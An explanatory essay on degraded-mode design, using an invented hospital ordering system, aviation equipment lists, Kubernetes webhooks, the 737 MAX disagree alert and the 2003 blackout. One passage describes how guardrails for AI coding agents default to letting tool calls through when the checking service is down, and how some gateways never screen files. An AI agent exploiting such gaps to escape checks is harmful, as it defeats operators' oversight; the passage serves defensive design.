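# Degraded-mode design for automated decision systems: when to hold an action and when to answer with less

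## What a system can do when one of its parts is missing

Degraded mode is the planned operation of a system while one or more of its components are missing or untrustworthy. A shop that takes only cash after its card terminal loses the network is running in degraded mode. Degraded mode matters for automated decision systems, meaning software that approves, refuses, releases or recommends things without a person working through each case, because they usually draw on several sources. These include databases, sensors, safety checks and outside tools, and at any time one of them may be down, slow, or running but returning wrong data.

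*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for describing computer failures. It calls the loss of some of a system's functions a partial failure if the system still offers some of the services its users need, and it calls the reduced condition a degraded mode. A specification may name such modes beforehand, such as slow, limited or emergency service. Naming them beforehand matters because software that happens to keep running after an unforeseen fault behaves in a way nobody designed.

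### An invented hospital

This example uses an invented hospital ordering system with three components. An allergy and interaction checker compares each newly ordered drug with the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines. A kidney-function lookup fetches the latest blood result showing how well the patient's kidneys work, which matters because many drugs leave the body through the kidneys and build up when the kidneys are weak. A guideline summariser finds and condenses the relevant treatment guidelines. The system uses these components both to release drug orders to the pharmacy and to brief doctors on a patient's history, current medicines, allergies, interactions, recent results and the guidelines' recommendations.

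Suppose the allergy and interaction checker stops responding, and a minute later a doctor orders amoxicillin, a penicillin, for a patient with a chest infection.

The system can act in full and release the order as if no part were missing. Most patients have no penicillin allergy, so this is usually harmless. That makes the option tempting, and it also means a hospital could run this way for months before a patient was hurt.

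The system can also hold the action, which means withholding or postponing it until the missing component returns or an accepted substitute has done its work. A substitute is another check or data source, often a person, that does part of the missing component's work. If prescription-checking software is down, for example, the substitute might be a pharmacist who opens the patient's record and reads the allergy list herself. She will very likely catch a penicillin allergy, but she may do worse than the software on an obscure interaction in a list of fourteen medicines.

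Suppose instead that the checker is working again but the guideline summariser is down when a doctor asks for a briefing. The system can give a thinner answer, which is an output produced without some of the components that normally contribute to it. The doctor receives the briefing without its guideline section but with a stamp, a mark attached to an output to show which components were unavailable and what that means for its use. The stamp might read "Guideline summary unavailable since 15:40. This briefing contains no treatment recommendations. Consult the guideline directly." If it read only "partial results", the doctor would not know which part to look up.

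Designers also have to rule out partial answers that look complete. Suppose the checker fails again, but this time it returns an empty list to the briefing software. A working checker returns the same list for a patient who has no interactions, so the briefing prints "Interactions: none found". The doctor takes this as a finding, although the check failed. It gives her a reason to stop looking, whereas a blank space would have sent her to the record.

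Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, where the system detects the loss and warns the user, from unsignalled ones, where it gives no warning. They also explain that when one component delivers incorrect service, this acts as an external fault for the component that receives it, which can then pass an error on in turn. In the hospital, a pharmacy program that skips manual review whenever the interactions field contains "none found" would pass on errors this way without a human reading anything.

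Engineers commonly call this silent failure, meaning a failure that leaves the output looking normal, so neither the user nor the next program is alerted to it. In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues use the same term for nearly the opposite, a system that delivers no service at all, which a user waiting for an answer usually notices.

### The standard terms

Several trades worked out names for these responses more or less separately. The plain senses are these.

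| Term | Meaning | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A condition in which the system can wait without causing harm | A lift standing level with a floor, doors open |
| Fail-closed | A check cannot run, so the system blocks the action | A card-operated door that stays locked from outside in a power cut |
| Fail-open | A check cannot run, so the system lets the action through | A car-park barrier that goes up when the ticket machine breaks |
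| Fail-safe | After a fault the system stops its function and moves to a safe state | A gas heater whose valve shuts when the flame goes out |
| Fail-operational | After a fault the system carries on at full performance | A building whose generator keeps every light on when the grid fails |
| Graceful degradation | After a fault the system carries on at reduced performance | A car that gets its driver home slowly after an engine fault |

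Fail-closed and fail-open describe checks, and fail-open has a bad reputation in software security. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists it as *CWE-636*, which describes a product designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available ones. One example is a network switch, which normally uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the intended machine. If an attacker floods the table until it overflows, the switch may start sending every message to every machine, including the attacker's. The network still works, so users don't report a problem. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs low, and warns that they give administrators a false sense of security.

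The terms for whole systems are less well defined. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature on vehicles and found many publications that used fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe without defining them. The definitions they did find conflicted. Some authors used fail-operational to mean full service despite the fault, others to mean just enough service to reach a stopping place.

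Their repair is a small piece of mathematics. Take any combination of faults *f*. The system's operability *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system is in a safe state while still providing its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped providing the function, and −1 in every other case. When *o*(*f*) is 1, one more comparison is needed, between the performance available under the fault, *p*ₐ(*f*), and the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ, which is what a fault-free system should deliver. The labels follow:

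- *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ: fail-operational
- *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ: fail-degraded, their name for what the table calls graceful degradation
- *o*(*f*) = 0: fail-safe
- *o*(*f*) = −1: fail-unsafe

In the hospital example, releasing orders is fail-operational if a second identical checker takes over at once. The briefing without guidelines is fail-degraded. Holding the order is fail-safe if the patient can wait, and releasing it unchecked is fail-unsafe. "Act in full" therefore covers both the first case and the last, which differ in whether something else did the missing part's work.

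Stolte and colleagues stress that these labels apply to a system only for a given combination of faults. If the designers fail to cover even one combination, the claim "this system is fail-safe" is false. The hospital's plan to fall back on the pharmacist works when only the checker fails, but not when a database outage takes down both the checker and the pharmacist's view of the allergy list.

The scheme has no separate term for whether anyone knows about the loss. Stolte and colleagues do say that when a system runs below nominal performance, the layers above it may have to adapt, but those layers can hardly adapt to a loss that nobody reported. They also mention that electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on course, usually shows the driver an indication when it has shut down, and that dashboard light is an example of a stamp.

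The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term *fail soft* for shutting down only the non-essential functions that a failure affects. This is graceful degradation described by what the system drops. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) explains that in machine learning, graceful degradation usually concerns a model whose inputs drift away from its training data. Every part of such a system may be present and working.

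### Why "fail-safe" does not pick the response

Telling a designer to make a system fail-safe is an incomplete instruction, as electronic door locks show. When the power or the door controller fails, a fail-safe lock is unlocked and a fail-secure lock is locked, and both are legitimate products. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin on the research buildings of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, with an exception where people may need to get in fast in an emergency. (The labels describe the outside of the door. People inside can generally still get out, though NIH notes high-security exceptions.) The choice depends on what is behind the door and who might need to reach it.

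NIST defines *fail safe* and *fail secure* by both the harm they prevent and the harm a failure might still cause. A *fail safe* system stops in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, but the failure might still compromise security. A *fail secure* system keeps its secure state, but the failure might still damage something.

The term "fail-safe" becomes more confusing when different trades work together. MITRE contrasts "failing safe" with failing open, so a software security engineer would call a design fail-safe if it blocks access when it fails, while a locksmith would call a door fail-safe if it opens. Asked for a fail-safe medicine cabinet, the two could deliver opposite products, each correct by their own usage.

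Definitions of "fail-safe" also differ on whether the term describes a behaviour or a result. Stolte and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one that ceases its function. Avižienis and colleagues define it as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. Their definition doesn't require the system to stop. The stamped briefing without guidelines could therefore count as fail-safe under this older definition, but it is fail-degraded under the newer one from Stolte and colleagues.

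A designer who chooses "stop and go to a safe state" still has to find a safe state, and a component cannot provide one by itself. Stolte and colleagues work through the example of a car with purely electronic steering driven by two motors. When one motor fails, its protection puts it in a well-defined condition in which it applies no force. Whether the car is then safe depends on the other motor. If that motor can supply all the force the steering needs, the steering is fail-operational; if it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If it can't supply even that much, the car is still in danger although the failed motor is in its well-defined condition.

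The same gap exists one level up, between the car and the road. Automotive standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for a state, such as standing at the roadside, that a vehicle enters when it cannot finish its trip. Some treat this as a safe state by definition, but Stolte and colleagues object that the remaining risk may still be unacceptably high. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) keeps the distinction between a minimal risk condition and a safe state for vehicles that a remote driver steers over a network link, where losing the link is the obvious fault to plan for. Similarly, a held order in the hospital causes no problem for the ordering software, but it is a safe state only if the patient can do without the drug for that long.

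### The rule in its simplest form

If the missing part was what made the action safe, hold the action. Otherwise go ahead, and say what was missing.

The rule divides components into two kinds. A safety component is one whose absence makes harm from a given action more likely or more severe. An insight component is one whose absence makes an answer less detailed or less accurate without making the given action unsafe. The allergy and interaction checker is a safety component for releasing the amoxicillin order, so the order waits for the checker or the pharmacist. The guideline summariser is an insight component for the briefing, so the briefing goes out with its stamp.

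Two simpler policies, always holding and always proceeding, would both fail in the invented hospital. Always holding would deny the doctor her whole briefing because the guideline tool was down, even though the allergies, medicines and blood results were available. If the system always proceeded, the allergy check would protect patients only when the software was working. The rule avoids both mistakes, but it requires several things that are hard to get.

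The system has to detect the loss, and the mechanisms that detect it can fail. Avižienis and colleagues list two ways: a false alarm when nothing has gone wrong, and no alarm when something has. Holding an action also carries risk, because an infection can get worse while the checker restarts. A stamp helps only if the doctor, or the program that reads the briefing for her, acts differently because of it, and a stamp that has appeared every afternoon for a month may well go unread.

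Someone first has to decide which components are which. This is harder than it looks because both definitions refer to "a given action", so a component's class can change with the action. The kidney-function lookup is a safety component when the order is for a drug that becomes toxic in a patient with weak kidneys. In the briefing, a kidney result marked as missing is a nuisance that the doctor can fix by calling the laboratory.

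## Deciding which parts make an action safe and which only add insight

The importance of a component depends on the action, so a designer does better to start from one action and take components away from it than to ask which components on a list are important. This removal test has four steps.

1. Name the action, narrowly enough to say what harm it could do. "Release an order for amoxicillin" will do. "Support prescribing" will not.
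2. Remove one component on paper and suppose that the action goes ahead anyway.
3. Ask whether harm from the action becomes likelier or worse.
4. Ask whether anything else would catch the problem in time, and whether that other thing still works when the component is gone.

If losing a part makes harm neither more likely nor worse, the part is an insight component for that action. If losing it does make harm more likely or worse, and nothing else would catch the problem, it is a safety component. Some cases fall in between. A later check that happens on every order anyway may make the loss harmless. But if a pharmacist reads the allergy list only because someone phoned her, she is substituting for the allergy checker, so the checker is still a safety component and the order waits until she has looked.

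Picturing an ordinary day can lead an assessor to misjudge harm, because removing the allergy checker then seems to change nothing. EASA's European aviation rules, *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), give four factors to consider before an aircraft may fly with a broken item: the lost capability or safety margin, the extra work for the crew, the worst failure that could come next, and the outside event that the item protects against. The last two require the assessor to imagine a bad day. The workload factor applies to hospitals too. A doctor can easily phone the laboratory for one kidney result, but phoning for thirty takes her away from her patients.

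### The hospital, pair by pair

The label belongs to a pair, one component and one action. For the invented hospital the pairs might come out like this.

| Action | Allergy and interaction checker | Kidney-function lookup | Guideline summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release an order for amoxicillin | Safety: an allergic patient could get penicillin | Insight for most patients, safety if the kidneys are very weak | Insight: the doctor has already chosen the drug |
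| Release an order for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys | Safety | Safety: the right dose depends on the result | Insight |
| Brief a doctor for a routine review | Insight: any new order still goes through the checker | Insight | Insight |
| Brief a doctor who will give a drug at once from an open ward cupboard | Safety: no later check exists | Safety for drugs that the kidneys clear | Insight, if she knows the dose |
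| Send a briefing to a pharmacy program that skips manual review when it reads "none found" | Safety | Insight: the program ignores this field | Insight: the program ignores this field |

In briefings, the checker can be a safety component or an insight component, depending on what happens afterwards. If a doctor decides on a new drug during a routine review, the doctor has to place an order, and the order waits for the checker, so the checker only adds insight to the briefing. When the drug comes from an open cupboard, no later check follows the briefing, so the checker is a safety component there. If the hospital locked the cupboard and ran the check before it opened, the checker would be a safety component for opening the cupboard and an insight component for the briefing.

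In the amoxicillin row, whether the kidney lookup matters depends on how weak the patient's kidneys are, which the system would normally learn from that same lookup. A designer can use another source, such as a note that the patient is on dialysis, or apply the stricter label to every patient until the lookup returns.

Some software already decides what to allow based on both the missing component and the requested operation. *ADR-011* describes a program for administering clusters of computers. When a machine loses contact with the service that decides who may do what, the program allows only operations it can authorize from locally stored data. These are a fixed list of low-risk diagnostic commands and routine work that it can check against stored roles. It refuses anything that needs a second person's approval, because it can't verify who that person is, and anything that depends on complex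 rules. *ADR-011* rejects blocking everything because operators would be locked out during outages, "which is when they most need access". It also rejects storing the whole rule system locally, because some rules use outside databases that would be unreachable too.

### Getting the labels from a hazard analysis

A designer can work through the removal test on paper for a system with three components. Larger systems need a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt someone. Two common methods carry out this search in opposite directions.

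Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a list of every component, every way it can fail, and what each failure does to the rest of the system. Analysts usually score each row for how bad the effect is, how often it might happen and how likely someone is to notice. The hospital's checker would get several rows, including "gives no answer", "returns an empty list" and "answers for the wrong patient". The empty list would score worse than no answer because it is a silent failure. The removal test alone would miss this because it only covers what happens when the part is gone.

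In a functional hazard assessment, analysts take each function of a system, such as stopping a patient from getting a drug she is allergic to, and ask what happens if the system loses that function or performs it wrongly. In aviation, they grade the result on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic, separately for each phase of flight, because losing the wheel brakes matters a great deal on landing and hardly at all in cruise. The severity of a failure depends on the phase of flight, just as a part's importance to safety in a decision system depends on the action.

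The labels come from combining the functional assessment, which identifies severe losses, with the failure analysis, which identifies the components whose failures would cause them. *Graceful Degradation* (2025), a guide from the functional-safety consultancy Risknowlogy, uses the example of a fire alarm panel that also exports its event history to a building server and runs a web page for maintenance staff. When its processor is overloaded and the network is unreliable, the panel keeps scanning for fires and sounding alarms, but it postpones the export, shuts off the web page and shows "Degraded Mode" on its display. Risknowlogy advises running self-tests less often instead of dropping them, because essential self-tests support the safety function.

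A hazard analysis can still give the wrong label. The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX noted that neither the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787 nor MCAS, the MAX flight-control software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, had counted as "safety critical". Two 787 batteries were involved in fire and smoke incidents in January 2013, and MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes. In both cases the danger came from what the part did, so asking only what happens without the part would not have found it.

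### The minimum equipment list

Aviation has the most developed version of this sorting. Aircraft once could not fly unless all their required equipment worked. Regulators began to relax this rule in the 1950s, after experience showed that when some items broke, the remaining equipment was enough to fly safely. For example, according to AviationPros' *Minimum Equipment Lists*, a pressurised aircraft whose pressurisation has failed may still fly if it stays at or below 10,000 feet or carries oxygen for the people on board.

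A minimum equipment list is an airline's list of items that may be broken when an aircraft takes off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the system in *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). The manufacturer proposes a master list for the aircraft type, and a board of specialists and FAA inspectors develops it. Each airline then writes its own list for its own aircraft and routes. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but never looser, and the FAA must approve it.

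Anything related to airworthiness that isn't on the list has to work, so the list doesn't need to mention the wings or engines. If an item is left off by mistake and later breaks, the aircraft stays on the ground until someone decides what to do about it. Software lists often name the required components instead, so when a forgotten component fails, nobody stops the system.

The conditions attached to each item specify which flights can go ahead without it. A flight that stays out of icing conditions doesn't need working de-icing equipment, and an aircraft that won't fly at night may go without a landing light. Some entries also require a procedure, marked M or O. M means that someone, normally a mechanic, must carry out a maintenance procedure before the aircraft flies. O means that someone, normally the crew, must follow an operating procedure, such as planning a route along standard airways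 when the satellite navigation is broken. The FAA does not accept vague conditions like "may be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use". For one navigation instrument, it gives "provided flight remains below FL 240" (roughly 24,000 feet) as an acceptable wording, which a dispatcher can check.

The crew also has to know what is broken, so the airline records the item, puts a placard in the aircraft and includes the limitation in the flight's release documents. A separate list covers external parts that may be missing, and for these the placard has to be in the cockpit in clear view of the crew.

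Repairs also have a time limit. The FAA sorts listed items into four repair categories, and the limit runs from the day after someone records the fault.

| Category | Longest time before repair | A fault recorded at 10 a.m. on 26 January |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry for that item states | Depends on the entry |
| B | 3 consecutive calendar days | Repair by the end of 29 January |
| C | 10 consecutive calendar days | Repair by the end of 5 February |
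| D | 120 consecutive calendar days | Repair by the end of 26 May (25 May in a leap year) |

An airline with the right authorisation can extend a category B or C deadline once on its own, for no longer than the original interval, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. It can't do this for A or D items, though it can ask the FAA for more time. The limits make sense even for a part that a flight can do without, because something else could break during the extra days. The FAA warns staff that a fault in one system can affect whether a fault in another is still acceptable. Losing two items together may be unsafe even if losing either one alone is harmless, and a list that treats every component separately won't show this.

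The list applies until the pilot adds power for takeoff. If something breaks while the aircraft is taxiing, someone has to repair it or go through the list before the flight can continue. After takeoff, the crew follows the flight manual instead, because an aircraft in the air can't stop for repairs.

Cabin trim and other nonessential items go through a separate programme, and the eight questions that FAA inspectors ask about them come close to a removal test. Inspectors ask whether any operating or certification rule requires the item, and whether it could cause fire or smoke, affect other systems or people's safety, hamper emergency procedures, or add to the crew's work at critical times. The fire question covers the kind of problem that the 787 batteries had. Inspectors also ask whether the crew would need to reconsider the fault flight by flight. If so, the item's importance depends on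 the flight, so it is hard to call it nonessential under all conditions. An airline may not use this programme to put off repairing a fault if it can't find the underlying cause.

A hospital could write entries in the same form. One might allow briefings to go out without the guideline summariser for up to ten days, provided each briefing carries a stamp. Another might allow orders for drugs on a named list to proceed without the kidney-function lookup for up to three days, provided a pharmacist has seen a recent result. Gentamicin would have no entry, so orders for it would require a working lookup.

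### Settings that classify by default

In much software, a single setting controls the same decision. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many machines, is a common example. When someone asks a Kubernetes cluster to start or change a program, the cluster can first send the request to a checking service called an admission webhook. One webhook might reject programs that request administrator rights, while another might add a label showing which team pays.

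Each webhook has a `failurePolicy` field that determines what the cluster does when it can't get a proper answer from the webhook. With `Fail`, the cluster rejects the request, and with `Ignore`, it continues without the webhook. The rights check should normally use `Fail`, while the billing label can use `Ignore`. An administrator can also register one service twice, so that it is required for programs that handle customers' money (`Fail`) but optional in a test area (`Ignore`). If a webhook runs inside the cluster and checks requests to start its own replacement, `Fail` can block the request that would restore it after a crash.

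An administrator who leaves the field out gets a default, which was `Ignore` in the older `v1beta1` version of the Kubernetes interface and is `Fail` in `v1`. Leaving it out therefore used to let unchecked programs through and now blocks them. The default determines whether the webhook is treated as necessary for safety, even if nobody has considered what that webhook is for.

Guardrails for AI agents have the same kind of setting. A guardrail is software that checks what an AI system receives or tries to do against a policy. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes the settings in DefenseClaw, a guardrail that sends coding agents' tool calls to a service for checking. DefenseClaw has one setting for when the service is unreachable and another for when it returns a malformed answer. By default, it lets the agent proceed in both cases and prints a warning.

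The stated reason for letting calls through when the service is down is that blocking a developer's tool during a restart is worse than "a brief observability gap". Describing the outage this way implies that the guardrail only adds insight. That is reasonable for a developer whose agent edits files in a scratch folder, but much less so if the agent on the same laptop can delete a company's customer database.

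Cisco recommends settings by type of deployment. Developer laptops and best-effort production systems keep the permissive defaults. For "strict" production with a single customer, Cisco recommends blocking calls when the service returns a malformed answer but still letting them through when it is unreachable. An operator could easily expect more protection from a configuration labeled "strict". Cisco recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated systems shared by several customers. Because the settings apply to a whole installation or command-line session, reading a file and deleting one get the same treatment.

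The configuration also has an older field, set to "closed" by default, that the blocking scripts don't read. Operators can still change it in the editor, but this has no effect on those scripts. An auditor who finds "closed" in the file could wrongly conclude that the guardrail blocks on failure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX disagree alert

The dispute over a label became public after two 737 MAX crashes. An aircraft's angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift. The MAX has an AOA sensor on each side of the nose, and the "AOA Disagree" alert was supposed to light up when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had made the alert standard on the previous model, the 737 NG, after a customer asked for it in 2006. The AOA indicator, a separate dial showing the angle itself, was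 optional, and fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had one.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee traced how the alert stopped working on the rest. Boeing and its software supplier, Rockwell Collins, agreed in January 2014 that the alert should depend on the optional indicator. Boeing reversed this in November 2014, and early in 2015 the supplier delivered software in which the alert worked without the indicator. In May 2015 Boeing found a different bug: the alert could appear alongside a flag showing that one side had no valid sensor data, which made the comparison meaningless. The supplier fixed this in July by having the software confirm that the indicator was on display before showing the alert, so the alert never appeared on aircraft without the indicator. Boeing retested the flag, found that bug solved and accepted the fix, apparently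 without noticing the side effect.

Boeing discovered that the alert was missing in August 2017, three months after airlines started flying passengers on the MAX. AirlineRatings' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017* quotes Boeing as saying that an internal review found the missing alert "did not adversely impact airplane safety or operation". Boeing decided to leave the fix for a software update planned for 2020, and a representative authorised to review such matters agreed. In October 2017, one employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague argued that the alert was not a safety issue and that crews had no procedure for its absence, and suggested a less urgent notice, which Boeing prepared but never sent.

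So the label "not a safety issue" settled both whether to fix the alert soon and whether to tell anyone. Boeing could have put off the fix and still told users that the alert didn't work. Under the simple rule, an aircraft can keep flying without an insight component as long as its users know it is gone. But in August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described a working alert. A pilot who saw no alert could reasonably conclude that the two sensors agreed, even though the alert couldn't have lit up.

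Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed, bringing the death toll to 346. Early investigation reports indicated that faulty angle-of-attack readings had triggered MCAS in both accidents. Neither aircraft had the optional indicator, so neither had a working alert. About 200 MAX aircraft were flying without a working alert by the time of the Lion Air crash.

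Boeing defended its classification. Its *737 MAX Updates* (2019) argued that pilots' procedures and training relied on the airspeed, attitude and altitude displays and on the stick shaker, which shakes the control column when the wings are about to lose lift. A later statement, printed in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, called the alert and the indicator "supplemental information only". The FAA largely agreed about the hazard, and in February 2019 one of its review boards found that the missing alert "did not represent an unsafe condition". But the agency's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Committee in July that the alert still had to work because it was part of the approved design and therefore required on every aircraft built to that design. That requirement applies whether or not a feature is necessary for safety, so it did not settle the dispute over the classification.

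The investigators looked at a different action. The aircraft used for flight 610 had flown to Jakarta the day before with the same faulty sensor. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee counted the missing alert as one of three missed chances to find the fault before flight 610 took off. The company that refurbished the sensor and the mechanics who installed it could each have caught the bad calibration. With a working alert, the crew flying to Jakarta could have learned that something was wrong with a sensor and told the maintenance staff. The Committee also cited the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the lack of the alert, and of information about it, had made the crew less aware of their situation.

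Boeing's argument is fairly good for the alert paired with the task of flying the aircraft by its primary instruments, but weak for the alert paired with the decision to send the aircraft up again the next morning. Without the alert, a bad sensor is more likely to stay in place when that decision is made. The two other checks that should have caught it had already failed. Boeing acknowledged to the Committee that the alert would help crews make sense of an undetected sensor failure. Nobody can know whether the mechanics would have replaced the sensor if the alert had lit up, but the test is only whether the alert's absence makes harm more likely, and for the decision to fly again it probably did.

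### When people start to rely on an insight component

A component's label can become outdated even if nobody changes the component. This happens through reliance drift, in which users come to rely on an advisory part and other ways of catching problems fall out of use. The part is then necessary for safety but still labeled advisory.

Suppose doctors at the hospital first use the guideline summariser for convenience and still open the full guideline for the dose. After a year, most of them take the dose from the summary because it has always been right, and new doctors never learn where the full guidelines are. If the summariser then goes down, a doctor treating an unusual infection may guess the dose, and there may no longer be anything else to catch a mistake, even though the software hasn't changed. Managers can create the same dependence if they cut the evening pharmacist because the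 interaction checker catches most errors. That removes the person who could have checked prescriptions during an outage.

Drift can also come from a change elsewhere in the system. The angle-of-attack disagree alert dates from the 737 NG, which had no MCAS. On the MAX, a faulty angle-of-attack reading could trigger MCAS, which pushed the nose down. Knowing that a sensor was faulty therefore mattered more on the MAX, but the alert kept the same label.

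Written procedures can change a part's role even faster. Boeing told the Committee that the alert was never designed to prompt any specific action by the crew. On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin warning pilots that bad sensor data could push the nose down. It listed the alert among the signs of such data, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". This gave pilots on the equipped aircraft a good reason to watch for the alert, so "supplemental" no longer described it very well there, although the bulletin doesn't show that any pilot came to depend on it.

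The remedy is to repeat the removal test whenever the staff, procedures or surrounding software change. The FAA notes that an airline may need to revise its minimum equipment list when it takes on a new kind of operation, such as carrying passengers. A hospital can also check for drift directly by counting how often doctors open the full guideline after reading a summary. If the count has fallen close to zero, the summariser probably needs a new label. The hospital can also run an announced drill, switching the summariser off for an hour on a quiet afternoon to see whether doctors can still find the dose.

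## Noticing that a part is missing

Even if every label is correct, the hospital's software will release the amoxicillin order unchecked when it gets no signal that the allergy checker has stopped. The system stays in its normal mode until someone or something detects the loss, so it won't hold the action, call in a substitute or mark its answer as incomplete before then.

Alarms and warnings are especially hard to monitor because they normally produce no output. Like the empty interactions list, a quiet alarm looks the same whether nothing is wrong or the alarm has failed. People tend to assume nothing is wrong, since that has nearly always been true before.

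### The alarm that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran part of the grid from a control room. The operators could not watch every line and voltage at once, so they relied on software that sounded an alarm when equipment changed state or went past a limit.

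FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then apparently stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control software mostly kept collecting good measurements. Operators who knew the alarms had failed could have kept watch by checking the screens by hand, though slowly. An alarm system can warn people when it fails, but this one had no such function.

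At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and everything on it moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled there, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who began repairs without telling the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and nobody checked with the operators.

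The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a high-voltage line that had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Later calls, including some from a nuclear plant, didn't alert the operators to the growing problem either. Paper charts in the room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

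Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines touched trees and shut down. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the IT staff that the alarms weren't working. They discussed a full restart but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left the operators with even less to work with for a while. A restart would probably have been easier to accept an hour earlier.

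Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout, since the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed untrimmed trees and weak support from the regional coordinator. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability body, NERC, rejects equipment failures such as "the alarm processor failed" as causes and points to what people and organisations decided or failed to do. That seems right for the alarm, because people had chosen to run a system that couldn't report that it had stalled, and a phone call from the IT staff at 14:54 could have told the operators to start checking by hand.

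### Detection methods and what each one misses

Designers have several ways to detect a missing component, and every one of them lets some failures through.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | A component that reports it could not do its work | A fault that the component cannot recognise |
| Timeout | No answer within a set time | A prompt answer that is wrong |
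| Heartbeat, a regular "still running" signal | A program or machine that has stopped | A program that runs but does nothing useful |
| Age limit | Data older than a set age | Old data with a new timestamp |
| Plausibility check | Impossible values or impossible jumps | Wrong values that look ordinary |
| Comparison of redundant sources | Sources that disagree | An error that the sources share |
| Known-answer test | A wrong result on a test case sent through the live system | Faults that the test case does not touch |

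Error codes, timeouts and heartbeats mostly show whether a component responds. Like a simple heartbeat, FirstEnergy's 15:08 diagnostics confirmed that the processes were running but did not show whether alarms were coming out. A heartbeat is more useful if the program sends it only after finishing a piece of real work. The alarm program, for instance, could have sent one each time it finished checking a batch of measurements.

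An age limit would have caught the flat lines on the paper charts, provided it used the time of the measurement. The charts were printing continuously, so a limit based on printing time would not have caught them. The hospital could make the same mistake by treating a kidney result from March as current because the lookup delivers it today.

Plausibility checks work better on a series of answers than on single answers. An empty list of drug interactions is plausible for one patient, but not for forty patients in a row who are each taking several medicines.

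A system with only two redundant sources can detect a disagreement but can't identify which source is wrong. A third source allows a vote. *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2026) gives the example of a machine with three speed sensors that shuts down if at least two report a dangerous speed. If one sensor disagrees with the others by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the control logic drops it and raises an alarm. The machine may then run on the remaining two for up to 24 hours. But voting fails if one fault affects all the sensors, such as a fault in a shared power supply or the same configuration error in each.

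Houtermans also recommends injecting faults to check that the system responds as specified. His own sample code contains an error that such a test could reveal. After the code drops a sensor, it raises an alarm with a message that either of the remaining two can now stop the machine, but it still requires both to read high before stopping it. If one of them sticks at a normal speed, the machine can overspeed while the operators believe they are protected. To catch this, the test would have to remove one sensor and make only one of the others read high.

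Known-answer tests come closest to checking whether the system does its job. The hospital could create a fictitious patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, order amoxicillin for her every few minutes, and raise an alarm if no warning appears. The order should travel through the same screens, network and database as a real one, with a block at the end so that the pharmacy doesn't dispense it. This would catch a checker that has stopped working, a lost connection or an empty list, but not a missing code for some other drug.

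Checking for a missing part requires an expected answer that comes from outside the component. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a classifier, never used with patients, that sorts messages in Kinyarwanda by medical urgency. When its files lacked the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers a model can process, the classifier still loaded without an error. It then gave well-formed probabilities that reflected how common each urgency level was in its training data, regardless of the message. Only a check against something outside the model revealed the fault. Elsewhere in the same project, an incomplete archive passed its checksum, a short code for detecting changed files, because the checksum had been computed from that same incomplete archive.

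A check may also never have run in the first place. AISIX is a gateway that screens traffic between applications and AI models, and its documentation page *Guardrail Behavior* warns that no guardrail runs on uploaded or downloaded files, even if the operator has set it to fail closed. The usage record for such a file simply has an empty guardrail section. An operator could easily read that as "nothing found". (Programming interfaces that AI agents call can fail just as quietly.)

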